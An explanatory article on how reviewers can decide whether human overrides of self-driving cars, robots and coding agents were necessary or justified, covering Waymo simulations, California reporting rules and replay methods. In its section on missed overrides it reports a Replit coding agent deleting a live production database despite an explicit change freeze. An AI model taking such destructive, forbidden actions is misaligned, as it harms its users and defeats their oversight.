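# Deciding after the fact whether a human override of an autonomous system was correct

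## What an override is and why its correctness must be inferred

Many automated systems run while a person watches, ready to take over. Self-driving cars carry a driver during testing, robot arms have a remote operator, and programmers watch software agents edit their files. An *override* is a human action that replaces or stops what such a system was doing. Engineers, regulators and the people who train these systems often want to know afterwards whether an override was correct. This is hard to establish because once the person steps in, the system never finishes what it was about to do.

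A collision in Mountain View, California, shows the problem. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself along El Camino Real at about 21 miles an hour. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began moving into the Waymo's lane to get around it. The test driver took control and steered right, into a lane that a motorcyclist had just entered to overtake. The Waymo and the motorcycle collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital. Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the state, gives the reason for the takeover as "an abundance of caution". A few weeks after the crash, Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reported that in the company's simulation the software slowed down, moved slightly sideways within its own lane and avoided a collision.

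If the simulation is right, the override was *unnecessary*, meaning no harm would have occurred without it. It may still have been *justified*, meaning reasonable given what the driver could know at the time (the driver had seen the car but not the motorcycle). Which standard a reviewer should apply is a separate question. The only evidence of what the software would have done is a simulation run by the company that wrote the software.

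The driver's action was also a *disengagement*, the switching off of a vehicle's automated driving mode. The term also covers cases where the software switches itself off, and many disengagements are routine. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, use the word for any event in which the automated mode goes off, and note that only a tiny fraction of these events are related to safety.

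Operators often take over a robot arm by pressing a button. In *RaC* (2025), the operator holds a virtual-reality controller. The arm follows the operator's hand while they hold down the side button. When they release it, the arm returns to following its *policy*, the trained program that chooses its movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot washing a cup. The operator may take over to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup, or to finish the wash. Only the first prevents a breakage, but a log entry reading only "operator took control" would fit all three.

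The software case comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents. One user asked for an update to a project's README, the file that introduces it to newcomers. The agent started running installation commands, and the user interrupted and repeated the request. The commands might have broken something, or the agent might have updated the README a minute later. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing.

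Users often interrupt an agent without thinking it has made a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 percent the user had changed their mind about what they wanted.

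A handover that the system requests is not an override, because the human isn't contradicting the system. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), a monitor watches a robot arm and passes control to the operator when the policy fails. A coding agent does something similar when it stops to ask a question. A reviewer of such a handover would assess the system's decision to ask, whereas a reviewer of an override assesses a person's decision to step in. Studies differ on which is more common, so we can't assume that either is rare enough to ignore. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse among open-source developers who had opted in to logging, with the agent asking in only about 3 percent of turns.

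### The missing counterfactual

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the human not overridden. Some notation helps to keep it apart from what did happen. At any moment when a person could step in, let $H_s$ be the harm that follows if the system carries on, and $H_h$ the harm that follows if the human overrides. Let $t$ be a stated threshold, say any contact with another road user. Then an override is

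$$\text{necessary if } H_s > t, \qquad \text{unnecessary if } H_s \le t.$$

An override produces $H_h$ and only $H_h$. The quantity that decides the verdict is the one that nobody gets to observe.

Since $H_h$ does not appear in the definition, the visible outcome is a poor guide to whether an override was necessary. Whether the Mountain View override was necessary does not depend on whether it was followed by a collision or an uneventful drive home. A necessary override can also fail to prevent the harm. Schwall and colleagues describe two real collisions that each followed a disengagement, and in both cases their simulation produced a moderately worse collision without the disengagement.

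Supervisors can themselves recognize that a robot might have corrected its behavior without an override. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), an experienced operator who had stepped in to save time conceded that it looked as though the robot would have gone back to the most efficient task "if I had been more patient".

After a takeover, other people on the road respond to the human driver, so their recorded behavior can mislead anyone asking what would have happened under the software. Schwall and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a self-driving car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, disengages the software, and resumes the original speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake and doesn't. If an analyst then simulates the car continuing to slow but leaves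 the rest of the recording unchanged, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

In a simulator, researchers can observe what happens both with and without an override. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, let a robot policy run until it failed, then restored the exact simulated state from around the time the failure began and had a person take over. They accepted 2,400 recoveries out of 2,823 attempts, and each accepted recovery pairs a failure without help with a success with it. But the experimenters' protocol set the moment of takeover, so the data cannot show whether people choose the right time to intervene. An annotator could also only narrow the start of each failure to an interval. And a run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished within one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration, so some slow runs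 might have succeeded with more time.

A weaker substitute is to compare similar situations. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) did this in simulation for an exploring robot. On average, the robot covered 7.7 square meters more after an intervention than when it continued alone under closely matched conditions (95 percent confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is decent evidence that interventions helped on average, but it doesn't show which ones helped, and many may have made no difference.

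### Four cases, two of them in the log

Whether the human stepped in and whether harm would have followed otherwise are separate questions, so there are four cases.

| | System left alone: harm above the threshold | System left alone: no harm above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Human overrides** | Necessary override | Unnecessary override |
| **Human does not override** | Harm occurs; a *missed override* if the human should have stepped in | Nothing happens, and nothing needed to |

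A log of overrides records only the cases where a human intervened, and in those cases nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had carried on. It omits the cases where nobody intervened, even though the result of letting the system carry on could be observed in them.

An override log doesn't show how many times a supervisor should have acted and did not, so it can't show what share of dangerous moments the supervisor caught. Suppose a log shows ten overrides, and reviewers somehow establish that nine were necessary. The supervisor caught nine out of ten dangerous moments if they missed one, but only nine out of a hundred if they missed 91.

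Missed overrides come to light only through some other record, usually because the harm was bad enough for somebody to report it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving AI agents, includes one in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Nobody interrupted the agent in time, so a log of interruptions would have had no entry for the deletion. According to the same paper, as agents become more autonomous, users have fewer chances to step in before an action takes effect.

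Schwall and colleagues needed two sources to fill the left-hand column for Waymo's driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Collision records showed 20 actual contacts over 6.1 million miles. The company also simulated what the software would have done without each disengagement, and 27 of these simulations ended in contact. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements produced no simulated contact, so nearly all of them belong in the right-hand column if the simulation can be trusted.

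Even the collision records are not a count of missed overrides. In eight of the actual collisions, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic, and it is hard to see what a person at the wheel should have done about that. One of those eight Waymos had nobody at the wheel. Neither source includes near misses that no one acted on.

*Body and Soul* (2026) comes closer to a complete table, for a robot policy supervised by another AI model instead of a person. The researchers ran the same simulated scenes with and without the supervisor, counting an unfinished task as the harm. Of 79 failures with an identifiable cause, supervision turned 35 into successes. But the robot also failed 11 tasks under supervision that it completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In 48 scenes the robot failed both ways, and the supervisor had intervened in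 46 of them. Without the unsupervised runs, the researchers could not have distinguished the 11 lost tasks from scenes where the robot would have failed anyway.

### A legal definition that depends on the counterfactual

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements annually. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a deactivation of the automated mode as a disengagement when a failure of the technology was detected or when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" that the test driver disengage and take immediate manual control. Companies also had to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement.

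The second situation arises only when safe operation "requires" the takeover, which depends on what the car would otherwise have done. Read literally, the definition meant that each company had to judge this counterfactual before it could decide whether it had anything to report. A rule based on whether the driver felt unsafe would have avoided this, because the driver could have answered on the spot.

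The number of takeovers that count as required depends heavily on what "required" means. Fortune (2016) reported early figures from Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo. Drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times. Google ran those events through its simulator and concluded that in 13 of them the driver had prevented the car from making contact with something. All 69 takeovers were required if a safety reason is enough, but only 13 were if the car would otherwise have had to make contact.

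The regulator, California DMV, offers a third reading. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that dropped disengagement reporting describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation" of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is hard to reconcile with the text of the regulation, because it would make the word "requires" redundant.

### Who needs the verdict

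Engineers use the verdict on an override to decide what to fix. At Waymo, according to Schwall and colleagues, analysts simulate what would have happened after each disengagement. If the simulation shows a way to improve the software, they develop a change and test it against that simulation. The company also adds the event to a library of scenarios for testing future versions. A wrong verdict leads engineers to repair behavior that was fine or to miss a real fault.

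Companies and regulators use the totals as evidence about safety. The last California reports under the old rule covered more than 9 million miles driven by test fleets in the twelve months to the end of November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

Training pipelines use overrides as examples to learn from. In HG-DAgger, as Li and colleagues summarize it, a person decides when to take over from a robot and when to give control back, and the robot learns to imitate the corrections. This works well if the person was right. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested that assumption with eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely, each supervising three simulated tasks. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, on a reference measure of how good each action was for the task.

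A single event can go to all three users, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that one intervention may be counted as safety, as training data and as evidence of autonomy unless the records keep those roles separate. The users also ask somewhat different questions. An operator who repositions the cup may have made a better move than the robot would have, which is useful for training even though the cup was never going to fall.

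The recorded verdict on an override is its *label*, and reviewers have four main ways to reach one. A *replay* restarts the system in simulation from the recorded moment of the override and lets it continue. Repeated *rollouts* simulate many continuations under varied assumptions, such as how quickly other drivers react, and yield a probability of harm. An expert panel studies the record of the event and judges whether the override was needed. In outcome tracking, reviewers look at what happened later, which is most informative when the override does nothing to prevent the feared harm. For example, if a doctor dismisses an automated warning, the patient's later records may show whether the warning was right.

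## Choosing the standard of correctness and writing the labeling rule

Before reviewers label an override, they have to agree on what they mean by a correct one. They can ask whether it was necessary or whether it was justified, in the senses already defined. They can also ask whether it was *beneficial*, meaning that things turned out better than they would have if the system had carried on. In the notation above, a beneficial override has

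$$H_h < H_s,$$

where $H_h$ includes any harm that the override itself caused. Neither this condition nor the one for necessity settles whether an override was justified, since the human doesn't know $H_s$ or $H_h$ when deciding.

If Waymo's simulation is right, the Mountain View takeover was unnecessary and harmful, though it may still have been justified. Two of Waymo's real collisions would have been moderately worse without a disengagement, so those takeovers were necessary and beneficial even though the car crashed each time. An override can also be necessary and beneficial by luck. If a bored operator takes over for something to do when the software has failed to notice a cyclist ahead, the override meets both tests, but nothing the operator knew justified it.

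Brad Templeton, who once worked on Google's car, gives an example of a justified override in Robohub's *Google's detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016). Nobody would let a test car keep driving itself toward jaywalking schoolchildren to see what it does. The driver takes over, and engineers later simulate what the car would have done. If the simulated car stops well short of the children, the override was unnecessary, but the driver was still right to make it.

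An engineer looking for software faults mostly needs to know whether an override was necessary. A manager assessing the driver should care whether it was justified. Someone deciding whether a human supervisor makes the system safer mostly needs to know whether overrides are beneficial.

### Decision, timing and execution

The Mountain View driver took control and then steered into the next lane, and the steering caused the harm. If the driver had taken over but only slowed down within the lane, which is roughly what the software did in simulation, there might have been no collision. A single verdict on the whole event can't separate the takeover from the steering, so reviewers need separate entries for the decision to take over, the timing of the takeover, and what the human did afterwards.

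Carrying out a takeover well is no evidence that the decision to take over was correct. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) measured vehicle stability after a takeover, drivers' reported mental effort and their reaction time. A driver could do well on all three measures even if the takeover was unnecessary.

Timing is easy to measure when the system asks for help, because reviewers can measure from the request. In its annual disengagement report to California, Waymo (2016) gave an average of 0.90 seconds between such an alert and the driver taking control. When a driver steps in unprompted, there is no alert to measure from, but reviewers can estimate the last moment at which a takeover would still have prevented the harm and compare the actual takeover with that. If the driver acted after that moment, the decision may have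 been right but too late.

### Small probabilities and large harms

Whether an override was justified depends on how likely the harm looked, how bad it would have been and what it cost to step in. Let $p$ be the probability, on the information then available, that harm follows if the system carries on. Let $H$ be the cost of that harm and $C$ the cost of overriding, in the same units. The override is justified when

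$$p \times H > C.$$

Suppose $p = 0.02$, $H = 1{,}000$ and $C = 5$. The expected harm is 20, four times the cost of stepping in, so the driver should override. In 1,000 such situations, overriding costs 5,000 and prevents about 20 harms totaling 20,000, while the other 980 or so overrides prevent nothing. A reviewer who correctly judges whether each override prevented harm will therefore label about 98 percent of the overrides unnecessary, although the driver was right to override every time. With the same $H$ and $C$, overriding is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above $C/H = 0.005$, and just above that threshold about 99.5 percent of overrides would be unnecessary.

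When a missed override could do serious harm and an unnecessary one does little, as is usually the case in a test fleet, a high share of a good supervisor's overrides will be unnecessary. That share alone therefore isn't evidence of poor judgment. Waymo told California that its objective during testing was "not to minimize disengagements", and that its drivers took control if they had any doubt about continuing in autonomous mode.

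The formula assumes that taking over removes the danger without creating a new one. If an override prevents only a fraction $e$ of the expected harm, the condition becomes $e \times p \times H > C$, and in the example the override stops being worthwhile once $e$ falls to 0.25. If steering into the next lane has a probability $q$ of causing an equally harmful collision, $C$ rises to $5 + 1{,}000q$. At $q = 0.015$, $C$ reaches 20, which cancels the benefit. A driver who hasn't checked the next lane has little reason to think that $q$ is lower than that, so someone could defend the Mountain View driver's decision to take over and still fault the lane change.

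In practice, the main difficulty is estimating $p$. No recording contains it, so reviewers have to rely on similar events or repeated simulations. People who already know how an event ended also tend to misjudge how likely that ending was. Reviewers may disagree about $H$ too, but writing down both numbers at least shows whether their disagreement is about $p$ or $H$.

### What to fix before the review

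Reviewers who choose their definitions after seeing the events can reach almost any total they like. A written labeling rule prevents this if it settles the following points in advance.

The first is the harm threshold. Schwall and colleagues counted any contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car, and graded each by likely injury, from S0 (none expected) to S3 (possibly critical). By the any-contact standard, 29 disengagements in their Phoenix data were necessary. In 27 of them, there was a contact in simulation but not in reality, and in the other two, the disengagement made a real collision milder. The number drops to 13 if the threshold is S1, at least a 10 percent chance of a minor injury or worse. It drops to 5 if the contact must be violent enough to set off an airbag, and to zero at S2. Because the company published the grades, readers can apply their own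 threshold.

The threshold can also be a near-crash rather than a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) sorts simulated runs by their minimum time-to-collision, which is roughly the time left before two vehicles would touch. A minimum of zero is a crash, and one above zero but no higher than 0.5 is a near-crash. Under a near-crash threshold, a takeover can be necessary even if the car would not have hit anything.

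Reviewers also need a time horizon. Schwall and colleagues simulated only the seconds after each disengagement, partly because other people's behavior is easier to model over a short period. A horizon that short misses dangers further ahead, such as a flooded underpass half a minute away. A long horizon includes too much, because a simulated car that drives for long enough will meet some danger that the driver knew nothing about. The rule should also specify whether the driver in the counterfactual may step in later. If braking five seconds later would have been just as safe, the early takeover counts as unnecessary when a later one is allowed and necessary when it isn't.

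US crash reporting uses a fixed window for a related purpose. According to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), companies had to report qualifying crashes if the automation had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. They therefore still had to report a qualifying crash if the driver took over two seconds before impact.

The rule has to name the software version under review, because the software keeps changing. Schwall and colleagues simulated each event with the version that had been running in the car. They thought using the newest version could mislead, because engineers had improved it using those same disengagements and it would probably have looked better. Using the version in the car is the right choice for labeling a past override. To check whether they have since fixed the problem, engineers can also run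 the new version and store that result separately.

Many overrides have little to do with collisions. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. They took over when they expected the system to fail, when it steered erratically or ran red lights, and when they thought it unsuited to the weather or the road. Some also took over because passengers were uncomfortable or other drivers were angry. If the labeling rule counts only collisions as harm, it labels an override that stops a car from running a red light at an empty junction as unnecessary, which most people would find strange. The rule can avoid this by counting traffic violations as harm too, with a separate label so that they don't inflate the number of prevented collisions. Discomfort can also have its own label.

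Repeated overrides need a grouping rule. Waymo noted that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day. A log might contain two necessary overrides and eight unnecessary ones made a few seconds apart at the same roadworks. The share of necessary overrides is 20 percent if each is counted separately and 67 percent if the eight count as one event. One reasonable approach is to group overrides that respond to the same hazard and review each group from its first takeover, while keeping the individual entries in the log.

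Finally, reviewers can't reach a verdict on some events, either because data are missing or because the verdict would depend entirely on one assumption. In one of the Phoenix simulations, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. Schwall and colleagues had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would do nothing to avoid the collision. That assumption is plausible, but the severity of the collision depends on it, and whether the cars collided at all may too. A labeling rule should state how much can depend on such an assumption before reviewers must enter "undetermined".

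Reviewers should keep undetermined cases in the totals. If 100 overrides include 10 necessary, 60 unnecessary and 30 undetermined ones, the true share of necessary overrides could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent. Leaving out the undetermined cases gives a single figure of 14 percent, which doesn't show that range.

### What to record

A reviewer can only apply these rules if the record of each override contains enough to work with. For a vehicle, that means at least:

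- the start and end of the override, and whether the human or the system initiated it
- the software version, and the version of the labeling rule in force
- sensor data from before and after the takeover
- the path and speed that the system was planning when the human stepped in
- the human's steering, braking and other inputs
- what the human could see, for example from a camera in the cabin
- the human's stated reason, taken before anyone shows them a replay.

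Regulators may ask for less data than a reviewer needs. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the text of the state's new testing rules, lets the department request up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a reported takeover, along with the system's steering and braking commands. The text doesn't mention data from after the takeover, which a reviewer needs in order to know how other road users moved. The department also dropped a proposal to require the software version in every monthly report.

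The stated reason is the best evidence of what the human believed, but it is easily contaminated. A driver who has watched a replay in which the car stops safely may remember being less worried, or may feel the need to defend the takeover. Waymo's two public accounts of the Mountain View crash, neither of which quotes the driver, show why an early statement from the driver matters. The collision report, which a program manager signed thirteen days after the crash, attributes the takeover to "an abundance of caution", which suggests a low $p$. A later blog post says the driver was reacting "to avoid what he thought would be a collision", which suggests a high $p$.

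A short list of reasons with room for free text would probably work better than an open question alone. The Tesla interviews suggest useful categories, such as expected failure, unwanted behavior, unsuitable conditions and other people's reactions. Reviewers should treat the driver's answer as evidence about whether the override was justified. It can't establish that the override was necessary, because the driver doesn't know what the system would have done.

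### Google's 2015 report

Google's disengagement report for the fourteen months to November 2015 is an early public example of a labeling scheme in use. Google's test drivers disengaged the software constantly, often to take a break, swap drivers or return to base. Waymo later put disengagements at "many thousands" a year, most of them routine. Google also told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt about safety, whether the cause was the car or someone else on the road.

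Google reported 341 disengagements. In 272 of them, the software detected a fault and handed control to the driver. The other 69 were the safety takeovers mentioned earlier. In simulation, 13 of these ended in contact. Google classed the remaining 56 as significant for safety, although contact was unlikely.

Google had grounds for leaving out routine disengagements. Waymo quotes the California DMV as explaining, when it first adopted its definition of a disengagement, that it didn't want companies "reporting each common or routine disengagement". This makes it even harder to accept the department's later description of the old rule as covering any deactivation at all.

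The number of necessary overrides depends on where one stops. Robohub quotes Chris Urmson, who led the project's engineering, as saying that two of the 13 simulated contacts involved traffic cones and three resulted from another driver's recklessness. Over the 424,331 miles in the report, the possible counts are:

| What counts | Overrides | Miles per override |
|---|---|---|
| Safe operation required a takeover, in Google's judgment | 69 | 6,100 |
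| Simulated contact with anything | 13 | 32,600 |
| Simulated contact, leaving out traffic cones | 11 | 38,600 |
| Simulated contact, also leaving out other drivers' recklessness | 8 | 53,000 |

The last row no longer measures whether the override was necessary. An override that prevents a collision with a reckless driver was still necessary, so excluding it makes sense only when counting the software's own faults.

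The trend also depends on the threshold. Eight of the simulated contacts came from about 53,000 miles in 2014 and five from about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the average distance between them grew about elevenfold, from roughly 6,600 miles to 74,000. Safety takeovers, the larger category, did not improve nearly as much. Templeton reads their rate as rising because 29 of the 69 fell in the last five months, but Google's cars were driving more each month in 2015 than in 2014, so the rate per mile may have barely changed.

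The 69 cases are the ones Google selected as required for safety, so 13 out of 69, about a fifth, doesn't measure how often its drivers were right to take over. Google didn't publish how often its drivers took over because they had a doubt, so nobody outside the company can estimate what share of those takeovers were necessary. Even a very small share could have been consistent with good judgment, as the calculation with $p = 0.02$ shows.

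California has since moved away from judging takeovers by what would have happened without them. Under the California DMV text, companies must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations". A failure is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including one that only degrades its performance. A company can therefore no longer omit such a takeover because the car hit nothing in simulation. But it must decide whether there was a malfunction and whether the driver was responding to it, which may be difficult when the software works as designed in a situation its designers never foresaw. The reports exclude precautionary takeovers made without a malfunction, because the California DMV saw little safety value in counting them, so the takeover for the jaywalking schoolchildren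 would go unreported if the car was working properly.

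## Replaying an override in simulation

Google's 13 simulated contacts and the 29 in Waymo's Phoenix data both came from replays. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo made its replays, in six steps:

1. Restore the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the disengagement, along with its sensor record.
2. Run the software version that was in the car at the time, and let it drive the simulated car for a few seconds.
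3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user. If it doesn't, the replay counts as free of contact.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recording with a model of how people avoid collisions.
5. Check again for contact.
6. If there is contact, grade its severity from the type of object, the impact speed and the angle.

The model in the fourth step simulates a driver, cyclist or pedestrian who expects events to go a certain way. When something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking, the simulated person responds after a delay, within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. For the published results, each model always gave the same response to a given situation. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) add in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness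 Determinations* that the company also uses models with a range of responses.

Waymo also re-runs whole logs of past drives with a chosen software version, which is much easier to do on a large scale. But Webb and colleagues consider it more credible to simulate only the time after a takeover, because with that method the software actually drove nearly all of the miles in real traffic.

### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

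Engineers use "replay" to mean two things. In an *open-loop* replay, the software receives the recorded sensor data, but the car follows its recorded path whatever the software decides. The simulation company Applied Intuition (2021) explains in *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* that this can reveal what the software perceived but not whether a takeover was necessary. The recorded path after the takeover is the human's, so it doesn't show where the software would have driven. In a *closed-loop* replay, the software's decisions move the simulated car and the software must respond to the new position, so only this kind of replay can be used to label an override correct or incorrect.

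Even in a closed loop, the other road users may follow their recordings, so engineers have to decide separately whether to let them react. Waymo's first three steps use recorded traffic, and the fourth lets a road user react only if the simulated car has overlapped with them. *MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported that the self-driving industry still relied largely on open-loop replay with traffic that didn't react.

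A vehicle's *pose* is its position and orientation. Once the simulated car brakes or steers differently from the real one, their poses move apart, which is known as *pose divergence*. The recording then matches the simulated car's situation less and less, because the other drivers were responding to the real car and its cameras recorded the scene from the real car's pose.

In the Mountain View crash, the simulation diverges from the recording as soon as the test driver steers, because the real Waymo moved out of the way of the car on its left and the simulated one stays in its lane. The recording can't show what the other car's driver would have done with the Waymo still beside it, so Waymo's conclusion that its software would have avoided a collision depends on an assumption about that driver.

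### The braking example in numbers

Waymo's hypothetical about the pedestrian near the crosswalk shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose the car is going 15 meters per second, about 34 miles an hour, and the software would brake to a stop at 3 m/s². The operator overrides immediately and drives on at the same speed. Another car is 15 meters behind, also going 15 m/s.

In a pure replay the follower does what the recording shows and keeps going at 15 m/s. The gap in meters after $t$ seconds is

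$$g(t) = 15 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times t^2,$$

which reaches zero at $t = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 seconds. The follower hits the simulated car with a speed difference of 9.5 m/s, about 21 miles an hour. Going by this result, a reviewer would label the override necessary.

Now let the follower react after 1.5 seconds and brake at 4 m/s². The simulated car stops in $15^2/(2 \times 3) = 37.5$ meters, so the follower has $37.5 + 15 = 52.5$ meters available. It needs

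$$15 \times 1.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 4} = 22.5 + 28.1 = 50.6 \text{ meters},$$

and stops with about 1.9 meters to spare. With this follower the label is unnecessary.

A follower who took an eighth of a second longer to react would use up the margin. If the simulated Waymo brakes at 3.2 m/s² instead of 3, it stops 2.3 meters sooner and the follower hits it at about 4 miles an hour, which counts as a collision under Waymo's any-contact standard. Webb and colleagues report that Waymo checks its simulated braking on a closed course, by comparing how the real and simulated cars respond to the same command. In this example, the check would have to detect a difference of less than 0.2 m/s².

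### What the 2019 replays found

The Phoenix data come from 6.1 million miles driven with an operator in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven without one between January 2019 and September 2020. Disengagements made two of the real collisions milder. Schwall and colleagues count those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The figures describe software that is now about seven years old.

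Fewer than one disengagement in a thousand led to simulated contact, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or on average at least one every 210 miles. If the simulator wrongly showed no contact for one in a thousand of them, it missed about 29 necessary overrides, as many as it found. A replay method can therefore be right 99.9 percent of the time and still miss half of the necessary overrides.

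The simulated contacts were quite different from the real ones. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which someone drove into the back of the Waymo. Only two of the 29 simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 23 were sideswipes or collisions at an angle, such as with a car pulling out of a driveway. This may be because an operator can brake for a car that pulls out but can't do much about the car behind, or because the following cars in Waymo's simulations nearly always brake in time. We can't tell from the totals how much each contributes.

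Four of the simulated contacts follow the same pattern. In each, the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its signal on, another car tried to pass it on the right, and the operator took over. In simulation, the Waymo made the turn and the cars collided. Four similar results give engineers a better reason to change the software than one would, unless the same mistaken assumption about the passing driver produced all four.

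The most severe event in the data was simulated. A car turned left across the Waymo's path, and the simulated Waymo braked, slowing by 12 miles an hour before impact. Schwall and colleagues place this collision near the boundary between S1 and S2. If the simulated brakes had been slightly less effective, Waymo might not have been able to report zero events at S2.

### Collisions that would not have happened

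Schwall and colleagues describe these simulations as "informative, but not definitive". They point out that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some events without simulated contact might have ended in a real collision.

Recorded traffic can produce many false collisions. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four published driving systems in 656 episodes simulated from real recordings, running each episode once with recorded traffic and once with vehicles that could brake for the car under test. With recorded traffic, 195 episodes ended in a collision that wasn't the system's fault, almost always a rear-end collision. With reactive traffic, only 9 did. The system braked hard before just 6 percent of the false collisions, so a modest difference in speed is usually enough to cause one.

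Making the traffic reactive introduces the traffic model's errors. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few vehicles running a simpler car-following model, about half of the episodes changed outcome, compared with 5 or 6 percent when they repeated a run unchanged. The swap also changed the number of vehicles, so the model's behavior explains only part of the difference. They did not test whether their own reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. Waymo's procedure probably has less of this problem, since it models only the road users in conflict with the car, and only for a few seconds.

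Some researchers prefer to test with recorded traffic so that the traffic model's mistakes don't affect the score. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, trains its system with reactive traffic but tests it with recorded traffic. That makes sense for comparing two systems, because both face the same unrealistic traffic, but it doesn't work for labeling an override, which depends on what the real follower would have done.

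Reactive traffic can also remove the danger that made the driver take over. *DRARL* (2025) built training simulations from disengagements and noted that vehicles free to change their paths would probably not repeat the behavior that caused the takeover. If a van swerved into the car's lane on the road but stays in its own lane in the simulation, the software has nothing to avoid. To address this, *DRARL* used the reason for the disengagement when constructing the simulation.

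Suo and colleagues try to preserve the original event by giving each vehicle its recorded route and letting a trained model choose the speed and steering. After six seconds, the simulated vehicles were on average 5 meters from where the real ones had been, compared with 12 to 14 meters for rule-based models. That error is still much larger than the 1.9 meters that decided the braking example.

### Sensor data from the wrong place

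In the braking example, the simulated car stops after five seconds. By then the real car, with the operator driving, is 37.5 meters ahead of it. The real car's front camera may already be past the crosswalk and no longer show the pedestrian that the simulated car is braking for.

Applied Intuition describes one workaround, which is to run the perception software on the original recording first. The simulator then takes the road users that the software detected and recalculates their positions relative to the simulated car. This avoids generating new images, but it limits the simulated car to information that the real car's sensors could pick up. If a parked van hid a cyclist from the real car, the cyclist stays missing even when the simulated car would have had a clear view.

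The alternative is to generate new images from the simulated position. Li and colleagues do this by turning the recording into a three-dimensional scene. Even on the recorded path, the driving system UniAD scored 0.38 for detecting objects in real images but 0.27 in generated ones. Starting the car three meters to the side barely reduced the detection score further but halved the overall driving score. The researchers therefore trust a step of the simulation only if the car is within two or three meters of its recorded path, depending on the system, and within 10 degrees of its recorded heading. In reactive traffic, 64 percent of the collisions that were the system's fault happened in a trusted step, and the generated images may have caused the other 36 percent.

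The way a simulator draws a single vehicle can change the result. *RECAST* (2026) tested one driving system against another vehicle that cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and the outcomes differed with the method used to draw that vehicle.

Waymo has since developed the Waymo World Model, which generates whole photorealistic scenes for training and testing, according to Auganix's *Waymo Launches Generative 3D World Model to Train Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Such a model could in principle supply views that the real car never recorded. But Li and colleagues warn that generative simulators tend to be inconsistent over time and to invent things. This is a serious drawback when the label may depend on whether a pedestrian was there.

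A simpler error can occur when the driving software runs on weaker hardware than the car's. Applied Intuition notes that the software can then fall behind the simulation and react late. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 3 meters to the stopping distance. The result can also vary between runs, so engineers may notice the problem if they repeat the replay.

### Collisions that the replay misses

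Schwall and colleagues give the example of a driver who would have been distracted at the critical moment. A model with one fixed response can't represent both an attentive driver and one looking at a phone. If it represents a fairly attentive driver, the simulation will show no crash in some cases where the override actually prevented one.

The third step of Waymo's procedure has another weakness. A road user gets a behavior model only if the simulated car overlaps with their recorded path. The fourth step can therefore remove a collision that the third step found, but the procedure cannot find one caused by someone's response to the simulated car. In Waymo's hypothetical, the pedestrian stays on the sidewalk while the real car drives past. If the car had slowed down, the pedestrian might have taken this as an invitation and stepped out. The replay would not include this response because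 the simulated car does not overlap with the pedestrian's recorded path.

In the AETHER tests, collisions that were the driving system's fault rose from 113 to 139 when the traffic could react. In their abstract, Li and colleagues present this as evidence that recorded traffic hides some of the system's mistakes. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence at best.

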